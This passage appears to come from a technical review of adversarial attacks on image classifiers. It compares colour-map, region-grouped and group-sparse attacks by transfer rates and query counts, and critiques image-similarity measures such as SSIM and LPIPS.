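In the first comparison of transfer, ACE did much better than pixelwise attacks, but it also made much larger changes. Zhao and colleagues built adversarial images on Inception v3 and tested them on other classifiers. ACE's images fooled ResNet-50 16.4% of the time, compared with 5.0% for images from an iterated fast gradient sign attack, which is close to PGD. The pixelwise attack was limited to changes of 2 levels, while ACE's largest change was about 46.

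The AdvCF paper makes a fairer comparison. Zhao and colleagues adjusted the attacks until their transfer success was about the same as AdvCF's, then reported the settings this required. For the iterated pixelwise attack, the budget was 16 levels. The table shows the percentage of images that fooled each classifier:

| Attack | Inception v3 (white-box) | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | DenseNet-121 |
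|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelwise, budget 16 | 100.0 | 30.1 | 34.5 | 36.7 | 33.2 |
| ReColorAdv | 90.0 | 56.5 | 36.8 | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| AdvCF | 88.7 | 62.1 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 30.3 |

With 16 levels, a pixelwise attack transfers about as well as colour maps to three of the four other networks, and it always fools the network it was built for. Much of the transfer advantage in the earlier comparison probably came from the size of the changes.

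AlexNet is the exception, as colour maps fooled it about twice as often as pixelwise noise did. It dates from 2012, is the oldest network in the test, and may depend more on colour.

On CIFAR-10, the team also compared adversarial training on the two kinds of attack:

| Training | No attack | Pixelwise, budget 8 | AdvCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 7.8% | 7.1% |
| On pixelwise attacks | 86.7% | 49.6% | 16.5% |
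| On AdvCF | 87.2% | 5.5% | 54.0% |

Training on colour curves worked well against colour curves but not at all against pixelwise changes. Pixelwise training also worked well against its own kind of attack, but gave almost no protection against colour curves. This partly conflicts with the ReColorAdv results, where pixelwise training kept accuracy under colour maps at 50.6%. The difference is probably due to the limits on how much each attack could change a value. In these tests one segment of the curve could be eight times as steep as another, so AdvCF could change a value by up to about 122 levels, far more than the 8 levels used in pixelwise training.

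### Recolouring objects

One colour map for the whole picture changes a green shirt and grass of the same green in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tried giving each object its own colour curves and constraining some objects more tightly than others. In their example, a cat on a blanket looks more realistic when most of the change goes to the blanket, because blankets come in many colours.

*ColorFool* (Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro, 2019) describes an attack that shifts an image's colours. A segmentation network, which labels every pixel by the kind of thing it shows, first finds people, plants, sky and water, whose colours viewers know well. The attacker then adds random shifts to the two colour coordinates of CIELAB, a (green to red) and b (blue to yellow), and leaves lightness unchanged.

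- People do not change at all.
- Plants stay on the green side of a and the yellow side of b.
- Sky and water stay on the green side of a and the blue side of b.
- Everything else receives one shared pair of shifts, which may be of any size.

If the b values in a sky run from −40 to −10, for instance, the shift may be anything from −88 to +10, since a shift above +10 would push part of the sky into yellow. The shifts start small and grow with each failed attempt. A picture with plants, sky, water and other objects needs only eight numbers if each of these four categories forms one region.

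ColorFool thus comes close to the grouping by objects that Peng and colleagues had in mind, applying one shift per object in each colour coordinate. However, the accuracy of its regions depends on the segmentation, and Zhao and colleagues noticed artefacts where the segmentation network had got an object's outline wrong.

Shamsabadi and colleagues built images on ResNet-50 from 3,000 ImageNet photographs and tried them on two other classifiers. Success rates were as follows:

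| Attack | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated pixelwise attack | 87.3% | 12.3% | 8.7% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 88.9% | 54.0% | 76.9% |
| ColorFool without protected regions | 94.8% | 36.2% | 60.8% |
| ColorFool | 91.7% | 34.8% | 59.2% |

Protecting people, plants, sky and water from unnatural colours reduced transfer by less than two points. Hue and saturation shifts transferred best, perhaps because that attack can turn the hue halfway round the colour wheel on its first try. ColorFool starts with small shifts and stops at the first success, so its images tend to end up only just past the boundary between two classes. Shamsabadi and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the large changes that hue and saturation shifts make to the entire image, including regions where people notice odd colours. That explanation seems less likely, because ColorFool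 without protected regions also recolours the entire image and transferred much less well.

ColorFool fooled a CIFAR-10 network on 99.9% of images, even though the network had been trained on pixelwise adversarial images with an additional defence in its loss. The iterated pixelwise attack fooled the same network on 50.0%. ColorFool chooses its colour changes at random, but when Shamsabadi and colleagues ran it 500 times on each of 13 photographs, most runs for a given photograph ended in the same wrong label.

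ColorFool succeeds much less often against a harder target when the number of tries is limited. In the AdvCF comparison, it fooled Inception v3 on 60.2% of images with 500 random trials, while the gradient-based colour attacks fooled it on about 90%.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes cAdv, an attack that removes the colour from a photograph and steers a neural network that recolours it. The new colours tend to follow object borders, but pixels that shared a colour in the original may not share one afterwards, so cAdv does not apply a single colour map. Images with larger colour changes transferred better to other models and were more resistant to defences.

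### Borrowing colours from real photographs

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, argue that earlier attacks gave up too much freedom to keep their images natural. Instead of limiting the size of the change, they take target colours from real photographs. For each of 150 kinds of object and scenery, they build a library of 20 colour distributions. The attack on a picture then has five steps:

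1. A segmentation network finds the objects.
2. The attacker picks a random colour distribution for each kind of object and mixes them in proportion to the area each kind covers.
3. A colour map gives the whole picture the average colour and the spread of colours in this mixture.
4. The attacker repeats the second and third steps for 50 random mixtures and keeps the picture that a substitute model finds hardest to classify correctly.
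5. The attacker uses the substitute's gradients to adjust the map slightly.

The attacker goes through the last four steps ten times in total and keeps the best result.

The map has the form

x′ = T(x − μ) + μ_H,

where x is a pixel's colour in CIELAB, μ is the picture's average colour, μ_H is the target's average and T is a table of 3 by 3 numbers. Many choices of T would give the right spread of colours, so Yuan and colleagues use the one that moves the colours least overall. The final adjustment can alter each number in T by up to 0.2. For a colour 50 units from the average on one axis, altering one number by that much moves the result by 10 units.

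Although the attack begins by finding objects, it applies the same map T to all of them. T has only 12 parameters and is very smooth. If two pairs of pixels have equal colour differences before the attack, their differences are also equal to each other afterwards. T can stretch or compress the colours, but it can't turn one shade of grey into green and a slightly darker shade into purple.

The next table shows how often images built on ResNet-18 fooled three other networks. DeiT-S is a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

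| Attack | VGG19 | Inception v3 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 19.2% | 5.8% |
| Hue and saturation shifts | 46.9% | 31.3% | 22.2% |
| ReColorAdv | 39.9% | 38.2% | 17.3% |
| cAdv | 40.8% | 41.6% | 30.4% |
| ColorFool | 27.8% | 28.1% | 9.2% |
| ACE | 26.0% | 27.6% | 9.1% |
| Natural Color Fool | 72.1% | 48.3% | 32.8% |

Natural Color Fool transferred best to all three, although its lead over cAdv on DeiT-S was small. Its average success rate across all the networks in the comparison was 54.5%, between 15.0 and 32.9 points higher than those of the other colour attacks. These networks misclassify some photographs without any attack, and the first row gives that baseline. ACE's 9.1% on DeiT-S is only 3.3 points above it.

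The number of free parameters doesn't explain the ranking. On VGG19, Natural Color Fool, with 12 parameters, and hue and saturation shifts, with two, both beat ReColorAdv, which has tens of thousands. Both permit very large changes, which fits Peng and colleagues' finding that the size of the changes matters more than the freedom to vary them. But Yuan and colleagues ran every competitor at its default settings, and a stronger setting might have raised its transfer. They made no adjustment like the one that brought Zhao and colleagues' pixelwise attack level with AdvCF.

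*SCOOTER* (2025) still used the parameters from the original papers when it ran several colour attacks against ResNet-50 to generate images for people to judge.

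## Attack experiments that group pixels by region

Unlike a colour map, an attack that groups pixels by region can change pixels of the same colour differently depending on where they are in the image. Most of these attacks also differ in purpose, using grouping to reduce the number of queries in a black-box setting, where the attacker sees only the scores that a model returns. They keep to the small perturbation budgets of pixelwise attacks, so they don't use grouping to make larger changes look natural.

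### Why larger groups need fewer queries

Estimating a gradient from scores by raising and lowering each pixel value in turn takes more than half a million queries for a colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, found a method that needs fewer queries. They ran PGD until it converged and saw that it had moved most values by the full budget, either up or down. An attacker can therefore look for one sign per value and ignore smaller changes. Giving a whole block of pixels the same sign shortens the search further. On ImageNet, their Parsimonious Attack starts with blocks 32 pixels wide on a grid of 256 by 256, which leaves 192 signs to find, 64 in each colour channel.

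Suppose the loss is linear and the attacker starts with random signs, flips one block at a time and keeps every flip that raises the loss. If the gradients of the n values in a block are independent, testing a block raises the loss √n times as much on average as testing a single value. With 1,024 values per block, 192 queries raise the loss as much as 6,144 queries on single values. Those 192 queries test every block, so flipping blocks again can't raise the loss further, whereas a search over single values could continue through all 196,608 of them and end with 32 times the gain. Blocks therefore suit an attacker limited to a few hundred queries. Their advantage is larger if neighbouring gradients tend to have the same sign.

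Parsimonious Attack starts with large blocks of pixels and estimates how much flipping the sign of each block's perturbation would raise the loss. As it makes flips, it updates only the most promising estimates to save queries. It then tries undoing some of the flips, splits every block into four, and continues from the current signs. Most attacks succeed before the blocks become very small.

Parsimonious Attack fooled Inception v3 on 98.5% of images with a perturbation budget of about 13 levels and at most 10,000 queries. Successful attacks took 722 queries on average. The query attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which estimates gradients over tiles, reached 94.9% with 1,030 queries, and white-box PGD reached 99.9%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Parsimonious Attack did slightly better than PGD with the same budget, at 48.0% against 47.2%. Tying pixels together can't strengthen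 the best possible attack, but this result is consistent with that rule because the CIFAR-10 blocks start at 4 pixels wide and can shrink to single pixels.

### Squares in any position

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes squares at random positions instead of using a fixed grid. It first covers the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe up or down at random by the full budget. At every step it then picks a random square, gives each colour channel in the square one random sign, and keeps the result if it brings the classifier closer to an error. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, they start about 50 pixels wide and fall to 35 after ten steps and 25 after fifty.

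The stripes alone are surprisingly effective. At least half of the successful attacks on VGG-16, an ordinary network, needed only one query. Each stripe is a group of pixels that share one change per channel, and the pattern does not depend on the picture's content. Andriushchenko and colleagues found convolutional networks particularly sensitive to this pattern. Success against an ordinary network is therefore poor evidence that an attack has chosen its groups well.

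They also measured what the squares contribute. Using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a budget of about 13 levels, they compared squares with the same number of pixels scattered across the picture. They also compared one shared sign per channel with a separate random sign for every value. All four versions fooled the network on every image, with these average numbers of queries:

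| Pixels changed in one step | One sign per channel | Separate random signs |
|---|---|---|
| A square | 73 | 153 |
| Scattered pixels | 339 | 401 |

The scattered pixels serve as a random-group control, which the SPA experiments lacked. If gradients were independent, sharing a sign would make no difference in a linear model, because the sum of n random numbers has the same typical size whether or not some of them change sign at random. Sharing a sign made little difference for scattered pixels but halved the queries for squares. This is good evidence that neighbouring gradients tend to have the same sign, at least on this network.

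Squares also beat scattered pixels when every value had its own random sign, which agreement between gradients can't explain. Andriushchenko and colleagues point to the network's first layer, where each filter responds to a small patch of the picture. They prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square completely covers the most filter positions. With 36 pixels and 3 by 3 filters, a 6 by 6 square covers 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle covers 14 and a 3 by 12 rectangle covers 10. In their test, rectangles needed 93 queries on average, while squares needed 73. However, the proof concerns the largest possible response of a filter, and a strong response may not lead to a wrong label.

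On Inception v3, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and needed 197 queries on average, about a quarter as many as Parsimonious Attack did.

### Compactness against colour

Squares and grids do not depend on what is in the picture. Oe and colleagues tested whether the areas should follow its colours instead, which is the closest direct comparison of grouping by position with grouping by intensity. They divided images with SLIC, using ten weights on position from −1,000 to 1,000, the highest of which gives plain squares. They then attacked a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, using the same search method throughout and a budget of 4 levels and 500 steps for each of 5,000 ImageNet photographs.

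They described the areas with two measures. Compactness is the size of an area divided by the size of a circle with the same perimeter. A square of 20 by 20 pixels scores about 0.79, while a strip of 5 by 80 pixels, which has the same size, scores 0.17. The other measure is colour variation within an area:

√(sum of squared distances from the area's average colour) / number of pixels,

which they then average over all the areas.

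The attack succeeded most often with areas that were both compact and even in colour. This suggests that grouping pixels by colour alone or by closeness alone is not enough for a tied perturbation. Oe and colleagues therefore chose ordinary superpixels, with a weight of 10 and every superpixel connected.

The colour measure is flawed because it divides by the number of pixels outside the square root, which makes larger areas appear more even than they are. For the same typical colour distance of 10, an area of 100 pixels scores 1 and an area of 400 pixels scores 0.5. This could distort the comparison if the settings produced areas of different sizes. The test also used only one network and one random seed. SLIC compares each pixel only with nearby centres, so even a very small weight can't make it group distant pixels the way SPA's intensity bands do. The result favours neat patches over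 ragged ones, but it doesn't cover groups that span the whole picture.

### Superpixel Attack on 19 networks

The full Superpixel Attack looks only for signs, like Parsimonious Attack:

1. Lower every pixel value by the full budget.
2. Divide the picture into at most four superpixels, and treat each colour channel of each superpixel as a separate area.
3. Take the areas in random order. Reverse the changes in one area at a time, and keep the reversal unless the loss falls.
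4. After testing every area once, divide the original picture into four times as many superpixels and repeat the third step.

If SLIC returns as many superpixels as the attacker requests, the rounds have 12, 48, 192 and 768 areas. A 100-step search then stops partway through the round with 64 superpixels, and a 1,000-step search stops just before the end of the round with 256. In a 224-by-224-pixel image, each of the 256 superpixels holds about 196 pixels.

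The groups shrink as the search proceeds, so pixels in the same large group can end up with different changes. SLIC also redraws the borders each time, and a small superpixel can straddle two larger ones. Only pixels that shared a superpixel in every round are certain to receive the same change. Where the changes to neighbouring patches differ, they differ by 8 levels, twice the budget.

Oe and colleagues compared the attack with Parsimonious Attack, Square Attack and two versions of SignHunter, which divides the picture into rectangles. They used 19 ImageNet networks, most of them trained to resist attacks, and a budget of 4 levels. The table gives the percentage of images that four of the networks misclassified, next to the best result among the four older attacks:

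| Network | Best older attack, 100 steps | Superpixel Attack, 100 steps | Best older attack, 1,000 steps | Superpixel Attack, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, robust training | 52.6 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 62.0 |
| ResNet-50, robust training | 50.9 | 53.9 | 56.6 | 60.0 |
| Swin-L, robust training | 24.6 | 26.1 | 28.2 | 29.9 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 50.1 | 47.5 | 84.6 | 87.3 |

Across all 19 networks, Superpixel Attack beat the best older attack by an average of 1.65 percentage points at 100 steps and 2.10 points at 1,000. It won on every network at 1,000 steps, and at 100 steps it lost only on the ordinary ResNet-50, by about 2.5 points to SignHunter. The underlying percentages include images that a network gets wrong without any attack, so they overstate the damage any of these attacks does.

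The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of superpixels from that of the new search, because Superpixel Attack differs from every older attack in both its areas and its search. The choice of search can matter a lot. On the ordinary ResNet-50 at 100 steps, the four older attacks ranged from 33.9% to 50.1%, even though all of them used squares or rectangles. The earlier test on ResNet-18 held the search fixed and included plain squares, so it gives some evidence that the areas themselves help. Running the new search with squares on the other 18 networks would show how much of the two-point difference comes from the superpixels.

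The added cost is low in any case, since computing the superpixels took less time than running the network.

### SPARC and its comparison table

SPARC, the attack by Ho and colleagues, saves queries by first finding out which superpixels matter. It hides random sets of superpixels and records the classifier's confidence each time. A superpixel is important if confidence is high on average when it remains visible. The attack then changes the most important superpixels in small batches until the label changes. The size of the change at each pixel of superpixel k is

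B · wₖ / nₖ,

where B is a limit on the L1 norm, wₖ is the superpixel's share of the importance and nₖ is its number of pixels. If this fails, the attack makes stronger changes to the top 5% of superpixels, subject to a limit on the L2 norm.

This procedure is for untargeted attacks, which succeed if they produce any wrong label. For targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label, SPARC collects photographs of the target class and uses their differences from the original picture as possible changes. These differences vary from pixel to pixel, so the pixels in a superpixel all change by the same amount only if the attacker averages the differences within each superpixel.

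Ho and colleagues report these results for Inception v3. The sizes are on a scale where pixel values presumably run from 0 to 1. SimBA tests one direction of change at a time, and BABIES-DCT adds wave patterns to the image.

| Attack | Untargeted: queries | L2 size | Success | Targeted: queries | L2 size | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 72 | 2.62 | 99.6% | 1,614 | 0.48 | 65.7% |
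| Parsimonious Attack | 997 | 3.96 | 96.5% | 5,075 | 8.42 | 63.4% |
| SimBA | 1,433 | 3.96 | 99.0% | 5,762 | 8.42 | 74.4% |
| Square Attack | 1,100 | 5.0 | 92.9% | 16,746 | 3.0 | 78.0% |
| BABIES-DCT | 1,907 | 5.0 | 87.9% | 9,429 | 12.0 | 99.2% |

SPARC used fewer queries, made smaller changes and succeeded more often in the untargeted comparison, but the attacks worked under different limits. The untargeted figures for Square Attack are identical to those that Andriushchenko and colleagues published for Inception v3, where the L2 limit was 5. Square Attack uses almost the whole limit at every step, so the size of its changes doesn't show how small a change would have been enough. SPARC's changes averaged 2.62 under a limit of 20.

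An average can hide a few very large changes. If 90% of the images needed a change with an L2 size of 1 and the other 10% needed one of 17.2, the average would still be 2.62, but a tenth of the successes would exceed Square Attack's limit of 5. A change with an L2 size of 20, spread evenly over 5% of a photograph of 299 by 299 pixels, moves each colour value in that area by about 44 levels. A fair comparison would count only the SPARC successes with an L2 size of 5 or less.

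The row for Parsimonious Attack is harder to explain. Moon and colleagues' attack changes almost every value by the full budget. At their smallest budget on Inception v3, 0.01 of the range, the change has an L2 size of about 5.2, and the attack succeeded on 81.3% of images with 2,141 queries. In the SPARC table, it succeeds on 96.5% with a smaller change and fewer than half as many queries, so the two sets of results can't describe the same attack under the same conditions.

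In the targeted comparison, BABIES-DCT succeeded on 99.2% of images and SPARC on 65.7%, but BABIES-DCT's changes were 25 times as large. Ho and colleagues say that BABIES-DCT's wave patterns leave visible artefacts, and that SPARC's superpixels make the search for a particular label harder. Either claim could be true, but we can't tell from the table how SPARC would do with changes of the same size.

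SPARC's targeted changes are also oddly small compared with its untargeted ones, with an average size of 0.48 against 2.62. Targeting is the harder task, and any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so these sizes suggest that the untargeted changes were far larger than necessary for many images. Selection may explain part of the gap if the targeted average covers only the 65.7% of images on which that attack worked. A change of size 0.48 spread evenly over the whole photograph would alter each value by a quarter of a level and would disappear when the attacker saved the picture as an ordinary image file. If the change were concentrated in 5% of the picture, it would alter each value there by about one level.

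Ho and colleagues also compare SPARC with three attacks that use superpixels, which succeeded on 67.4%, 87.2% and 87.5% of images. They give no sizes or query counts for this comparison. Superpixel Attack's 87.2% nearly matches the 87.28% that Oe and colleagues reported for the ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 4, so it may be a result for that network.

SPARC's query count is still impressively low. It includes the queries for finding the important superpixels, so on average the attacker can have tried only a few dozen random masks. But SPARC combines superpixels, an importance map and an uneven distribution of the change, and Ho and colleagues didn't test the map with squares or with pixels changed independently, so SPARC may need fewer queries mostly because it knows where to make changes.

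### Choosing a few regions and leaving their pixels free

Group-sparse attacks keep the choice of regions and drop the shared change. They look for a small number of groups that are enough to fool the classifier, but let every pixel in those groups change independently. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Adversarial Attack*, introduced this approach with StrAttack, a white-box attack that minimises

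attack loss + γ · ‖δ‖² + τ · Σ ‖δ(G)‖.

Here δ is the whole perturbation, δ(G) is the part in group G, and the double bars stand for the L2 norm. The weights γ and τ control how much the overall size and the number of groups matter. The groups are 2 by 2 pixel squares for CIFAR-10 and 13 by 13 pixel squares for ImageNet.

The last term is smaller when the changes fall in fewer groups, because its norms are not squared. Suppose an attacker changes one value by 3 and another by 4. If both are in the same group, the term is √(9 + 16) = 5, but if they are in different groups, it is 3 + 4 = 7. Changing the values by +3 and −4 gives the same result as +3 and +4, so nothing encourages the pixels in a group to change in the same direction.

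StrAttack applies this term by treating each group's changes as a vector and reducing its length by a fixed amount. If the vector is shorter than that amount, all the changes in the group become zero. For example, if the amount is 2, the changes +3 and −4 have a length of 5 and shrink to +1.8 and −2.4. The changes +1 and −1 have a length of about 1.4, so both become zero.

An attacker benefits from being able to change the pixels in a group independently. If a tied attack applied a single change to each colour channel of a 13 by 13 square, and the 169 gradients in each channel were independent, it would keep a thirteenth of the untied attack's strength. If the gradients had a correlation of 0.1, it would keep about a third.

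Xu and colleagues compared how well StrAttack and the CW attack could make a classifier give particular wrong labels. Both succeeded every time or almost every time. On CIFAR-10, StrAttack changed 487 values on average and CW changed 2,956, with nearly the same L2 size. On ImageNet, StrAttack changed about 52,000 values and CW about 263,000, but StrAttack's changes were 56% larger in the L2 norm, and its largest change was about 19 levels, compared with 8 for CW. The claim that changing fewer values doesn't make the perturbation larger is therefore fair for CIFAR-10 but too strong for large photographs.

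The team also deleted CW's smallest changes until as few values remained as in StrAttack's perturbations. Only 6.7% of the CW images still fooled the classifier, which shows that the attack depended on its many tiny changes. It doesn't show that the remaining pixels were in the wrong places, because CW had optimised the size of each change in combination with the others. Optimising the remaining pixels again after the deletion would have tested location better.

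### Where the changes fall

The white-box attack GSE (Sadiku, Wagner and Pokutta, 2025) forms its groups during the attack instead of fixing them in advance. The first phase adds a penalty on the square root of each change, which pushes most changes to zero. After every step, the attack lowers the penalty near pixels that have already changed and raises it elsewhere, so the changed area grows outwards from a few starting points. The second phase changes only the pixels selected in the first and keeps the L2 size of the change small.

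The next table gives the average number of changed pixels and the L2 size for untargeted attacks on 10,000 images from each dataset. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Network | GSE: pixels | GSE: L2 size | StrAttack: pixels | StrAttack: L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 42 | 0.80 | 118 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,629 | 1.50 | 7,265 | 2.31 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 941 | 1.95 | 3,589 | 2.03 |
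| ResNet-50, ImageNet, adversarial training | 14,246 | 13.9 | 16,163 | 13.2 |

Both attacks succeeded every time, except that GSE had a 98.5% success rate on the adversarially trained network. On the ordinary ResNet-50, GSE changed 1,629 pixels, about 2% of the picture. (Sadiku and colleagues say 0.5%, but their percentages for targeted attacks imply pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, which would make it 1.8%.) The changes formed about eight separate clusters, compared with fifteen for StrAttack. On the adversarially trained network, GSE had to change nearly nine times as many pixels, by about 17 levels on average instead of 5.5.

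Sadiku and colleagues also ran two other sparse attacks on 100 CIFAR-10 images. The Homotopy Attack, which uses SLIC superpixels as its groups, changed 55 pixels with an L2 size of 0.64. SAPF changed 87 with a size of 0.41, and GSE changed 43 with a size of 0.76. The attacks that changed fewer pixels had larger L2 sizes, so pixel count alone is not enough to judge which attack alters the image least. Following colour borders gave the superpixel attack no clear advantage.

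In these attacks, a few small patches are often enough to fool an ordinary network. To check whether those patches lie on the objects that the classifier uses, Xu and colleagues compared the perturbations with class activation maps, which mark the parts of a picture that contribute most to a label. Their score is the L2 norm of the perturbation inside the marked region divided by the L2 norm of the whole perturbation. Over 500 ImageNet examples, StrAttack scored 0.77 and CW 0.65. Squaring these scores gives the share of the total squared change that falls inside the marked region, which is 59% for StrAttack and 42% for CW.

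A perturbation spread evenly over the picture would also score 0.65 if the marked region covered 42% of it, so the scores are hard to interpret without knowing the region's size. Still, StrAttack's higher score on the same pictures suggests that its perturbations are more concentrated on the relevant parts than CW's. GSE scored higher than StrAttack on a similar measure that uses the network's gradients instead of activation maps, but this result is less informative because GSE uses the same network's gradients to select pixels.

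If different networks rely on the same parts of an object, changes to those parts should transfer better between them. Images that StrAttack made against Inception v3 transferred slightly better to six other ImageNet networks than CW's did. On average, the target label was among a network's five highest-scoring labels for 26% of StrAttack's images and 21% of CW's. The gap was largest on DenseNet-121, where the rates were 26% and 15%.

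Ming, Ren and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training*. They trained a network to generate sparse perturbations and steered it towards the squares that contribute most to the label. Its perturbations generally transferred better to other networks than those from an earlier generator that ignored regions. But its images built on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-161 less often than the earlier generator's did, so placing changes on relevant regions doesn't help against every network.

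## Tests of whether the changed images look natural

"Natural" can mean three things in this research. Viewers may see no difference between the changed image and the original, find nothing odd about the changed image on its own, or still recognise the object. A photograph with a slight warm tint looks different beside its original but unaltered on its own. A purple banana looks altered, but people still recognise it as a banana. If an attacker neatly turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, the digit looks untouched, but people no longer read it as a 1.

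An image that nobody can tell from the original also looks unaltered and recognisable, as long as the original did. The reverse doesn't hold, and an image can look unaltered without being recognisable as the original object, or the other way round. It therefore matters which question each study asked:

| Study | Question | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Does the image look like an ordinary picture of the same thing? | The researchers themselves |
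| Sen and colleagues | Can people see a difference from the original? | 42 people |
| Laidlaw and Feizi | How far is the image from the original? | LPIPS, a measure built on a neural network |
| Yuan and colleagues | How good is the image, judged alone? | NIMA, a network that predicts people's ratings |
| *SCOOTER* | Does the image look unmodified, judged alone? | 346 people |

For both SPT and SPA, Peng and colleagues printed example images and gave their own opinion of them, without ratings from anyone else. Their definition of an SPA image has three conditions: the classifier is wrong, the change stays within the budget, and the perturbation has a structure similar to the picture's. They write the last condition as ε ∼ x but don't define how to measure the similarity, so nobody can check whether a given image meets it. They also assume that people would give the attacked image its original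 label. Every accuracy in their experiments depends on this assumption, because if an image has become unrecognisable, a classifier that gives it a different label hasn't clearly made a mistake.

### SSIM and why it favours tied changes

SSIM, short for structural similarity, is a common automated measure of how close two images look. It slides a small window over both images, computes a score at each position and averages the scores. For pixel values from 0 to 255, the usual formula is

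SSIM = (2μμ′ + 6.5) / (μ² + μ′² + 6.5) × (2c + 58.5) / (σ² + σ′² + 58.5).

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the original patch, and μ′ and σ′ are those of the changed patch. The covariance c is high when the same pixels are brighter than average in both patches. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical patches score 1.

If a patch has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 5, adding 20 to every pixel raises the mean to 120 but doesn't change the pattern, so c, σ² and σ′² are all 25. The first fraction is 24,006.5/24,406.5 and the second is 108.5/108.5, or 1, so the score is about 0.98.

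Suppose instead that each pixel moves up or down by 8 at random. The mean stays at 100, so the first fraction is 1. The noise adds 64 to the variance, which raises σ′² to 89, but c stays at 25 because the noise is unrelated to the pattern. The second fraction is 108.5/172.5, so the score drops to about 0.63. The uniform shift scores far better, even though it is 2.5 times as large.

A high SSIM doesn't mean that a viewer would miss the change, because the score can stay high when pixels change together, even by a large amount. Adding 140 to every pixel turns the mid-grey patch almost white, but the SSIM is 0.71, which is still higher than the score for the faint noise.

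The advantage disappears when a patch crosses the boundary between two groups. Suppose the boundary runs through the middle of the patch, with the same pattern on both sides, and one half rises by 8 while the other falls by 8. The mean, variance and covariance are the same as for the random noise, so the score is again 0.63. Within a single window, SSIM can't distinguish a clean step from scattered speckles. With changes of 20 in each direction, the score falls to 0.21.

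The score can be worse at a boundary between intensity bands. Suppose half the pixels have the value 95 and the other half 105, with the boundary at 100. If the darker band gains 20 and the brighter one loses 20, the values become 115 and 85. The darker half is now the brighter one, so c is −75 and the score is −0.30.

| Change to the patch | SSIM |
|---|---|
| Every pixel rises by 20 | 0.98 |
| Every pixel rises by 140 | 0.71 |
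| Each pixel rises or falls by 8 at random | 0.63 |
| One side of a region border rises by 20, the other falls by 20 | 0.21 |
| The darker band rises by 20, the brighter band falls by 20 | −0.30 |

Small groups make such crossings common. SSIM's usual window is 11 pixels wide. With square tiles 50 pixels wide, about 36% of windows cross a border. With tiles 14 pixels wide, about the size of the smaller superpixels in Superpixel Attack, 92% do. (Pixels near the edge of a window count for less, so many of these crossings cost little.)

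SPA's bands on CIFAR-10 are narrower still. In a patch with a standard deviation of 5, most values span about 20 levels and so fall into about 20 bands. The patch keeps its score of 0.98 if neighbouring levels all move by the same amount in the same direction, but the score averages roughly 0.2 if each level moves by 20 in a random direction. That is well below the score for pixelwise noise with a budget of 8. SPA allows both outcomes, so its images could score much better or much worse than PGD's.

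Some models of vision give tied changes no credit at all. Wang and colleagues use a model of the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change that a person can see. It sets a threshold for each pixel by combining two effects, the brightness of the surroundings and the amount of texture:

threshold = T + L − 0.3 · min(T, L),

where T is the texture term and L the brightness term. In a smooth area with a brightness of 200, T is 0 and L is about 4.7 levels, so the threshold is 4.7. With a texture term of 10, it rises to about 13. This explains why noise shows up in a clear sky before it shows up in grass. But the model takes no account of whether neighbouring pixels change together, so a uniform shift of 6 levels and random noise of 6 levels both exceed the threshold in the sky. The model was designed for hiding independent errors, and Sen and colleagues' macaw experiment suggests that it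 is too strict for tied changes.

### LPIPS and ReColorAdv

LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares what a neural network detects in two images rather than their pixels. Both images go through a network trained to classify photographs. At each position in several of its layers, the network produces a list of numbers, called features, that respond to patterns such as edges, colours and textures. LPIPS scales each list to a length of 1, takes the squared differences between the two images' lists, and multiplies them by weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. It then averages the results over positions and sums them over layers. A lower score means the images are more alike.

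The scaling step affects how LPIPS measures changes in contrast. If two features at some position go from (3, 4) to (6, 8), both lists scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the distance is zero. If they go from (3, 4) to (4, 3), the second list scales to (0.8, 0.6) and the squared differences add up to 0.08. LPIPS therefore measures changes in the ratios between features, not in their overall strength.

Laidlaw and Feizi measured the distance between the changed and original images with a version of LPIPS based on AlexNet. They varied the limits on ReColorAdv's colour changes and on pixelwise changes, and recorded this distance and the classifier's error rate. Adding colour changes to pixelwise ones made the attack much stronger, while the distance rose little and sometimes fell. For a given attack strength, combining the two kinds of change gave the lowest distance.

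This comparison is better than most comparisons of tied and pixelwise attacks because it holds attack strength fixed. A pixelwise attacker who raised the budget would have reached the same error rate at a greater LPIPS distance. The result supports adding tied changes to pixelwise ones, as Peng and colleagues did with SPA and PGD, but it doesn't show that tied changes alone look better than pixelwise changes alone.

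Allowing an extra kind of change could bring an image closer to the original. One likely reason is that each attack can then make smaller changes. Once the classifier is wrong, the attacker gains nothing from further changes, so a mild recolouring may reduce the amount of noise needed.

Using AlexNet could bias the measurement, since colour maps fooled it unusually often in Zhao and colleagues' transfer tests. If its features are unusually sensitive to colour, LPIPS would exaggerate the colour changes, and the combination's true advantage would be larger than Laidlaw and Feizi measured. Even without that bias, a distance computed by a network isn't the same as a viewer's opinion.

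### Picture quality without the original

Yuan and colleagues evaluated colour attacks with NIMA, short for neural image assessment. One version of the network predicts ratings of technical quality and another predicts ratings of aesthetic quality, and neither needs the original image. The scores were as follows:

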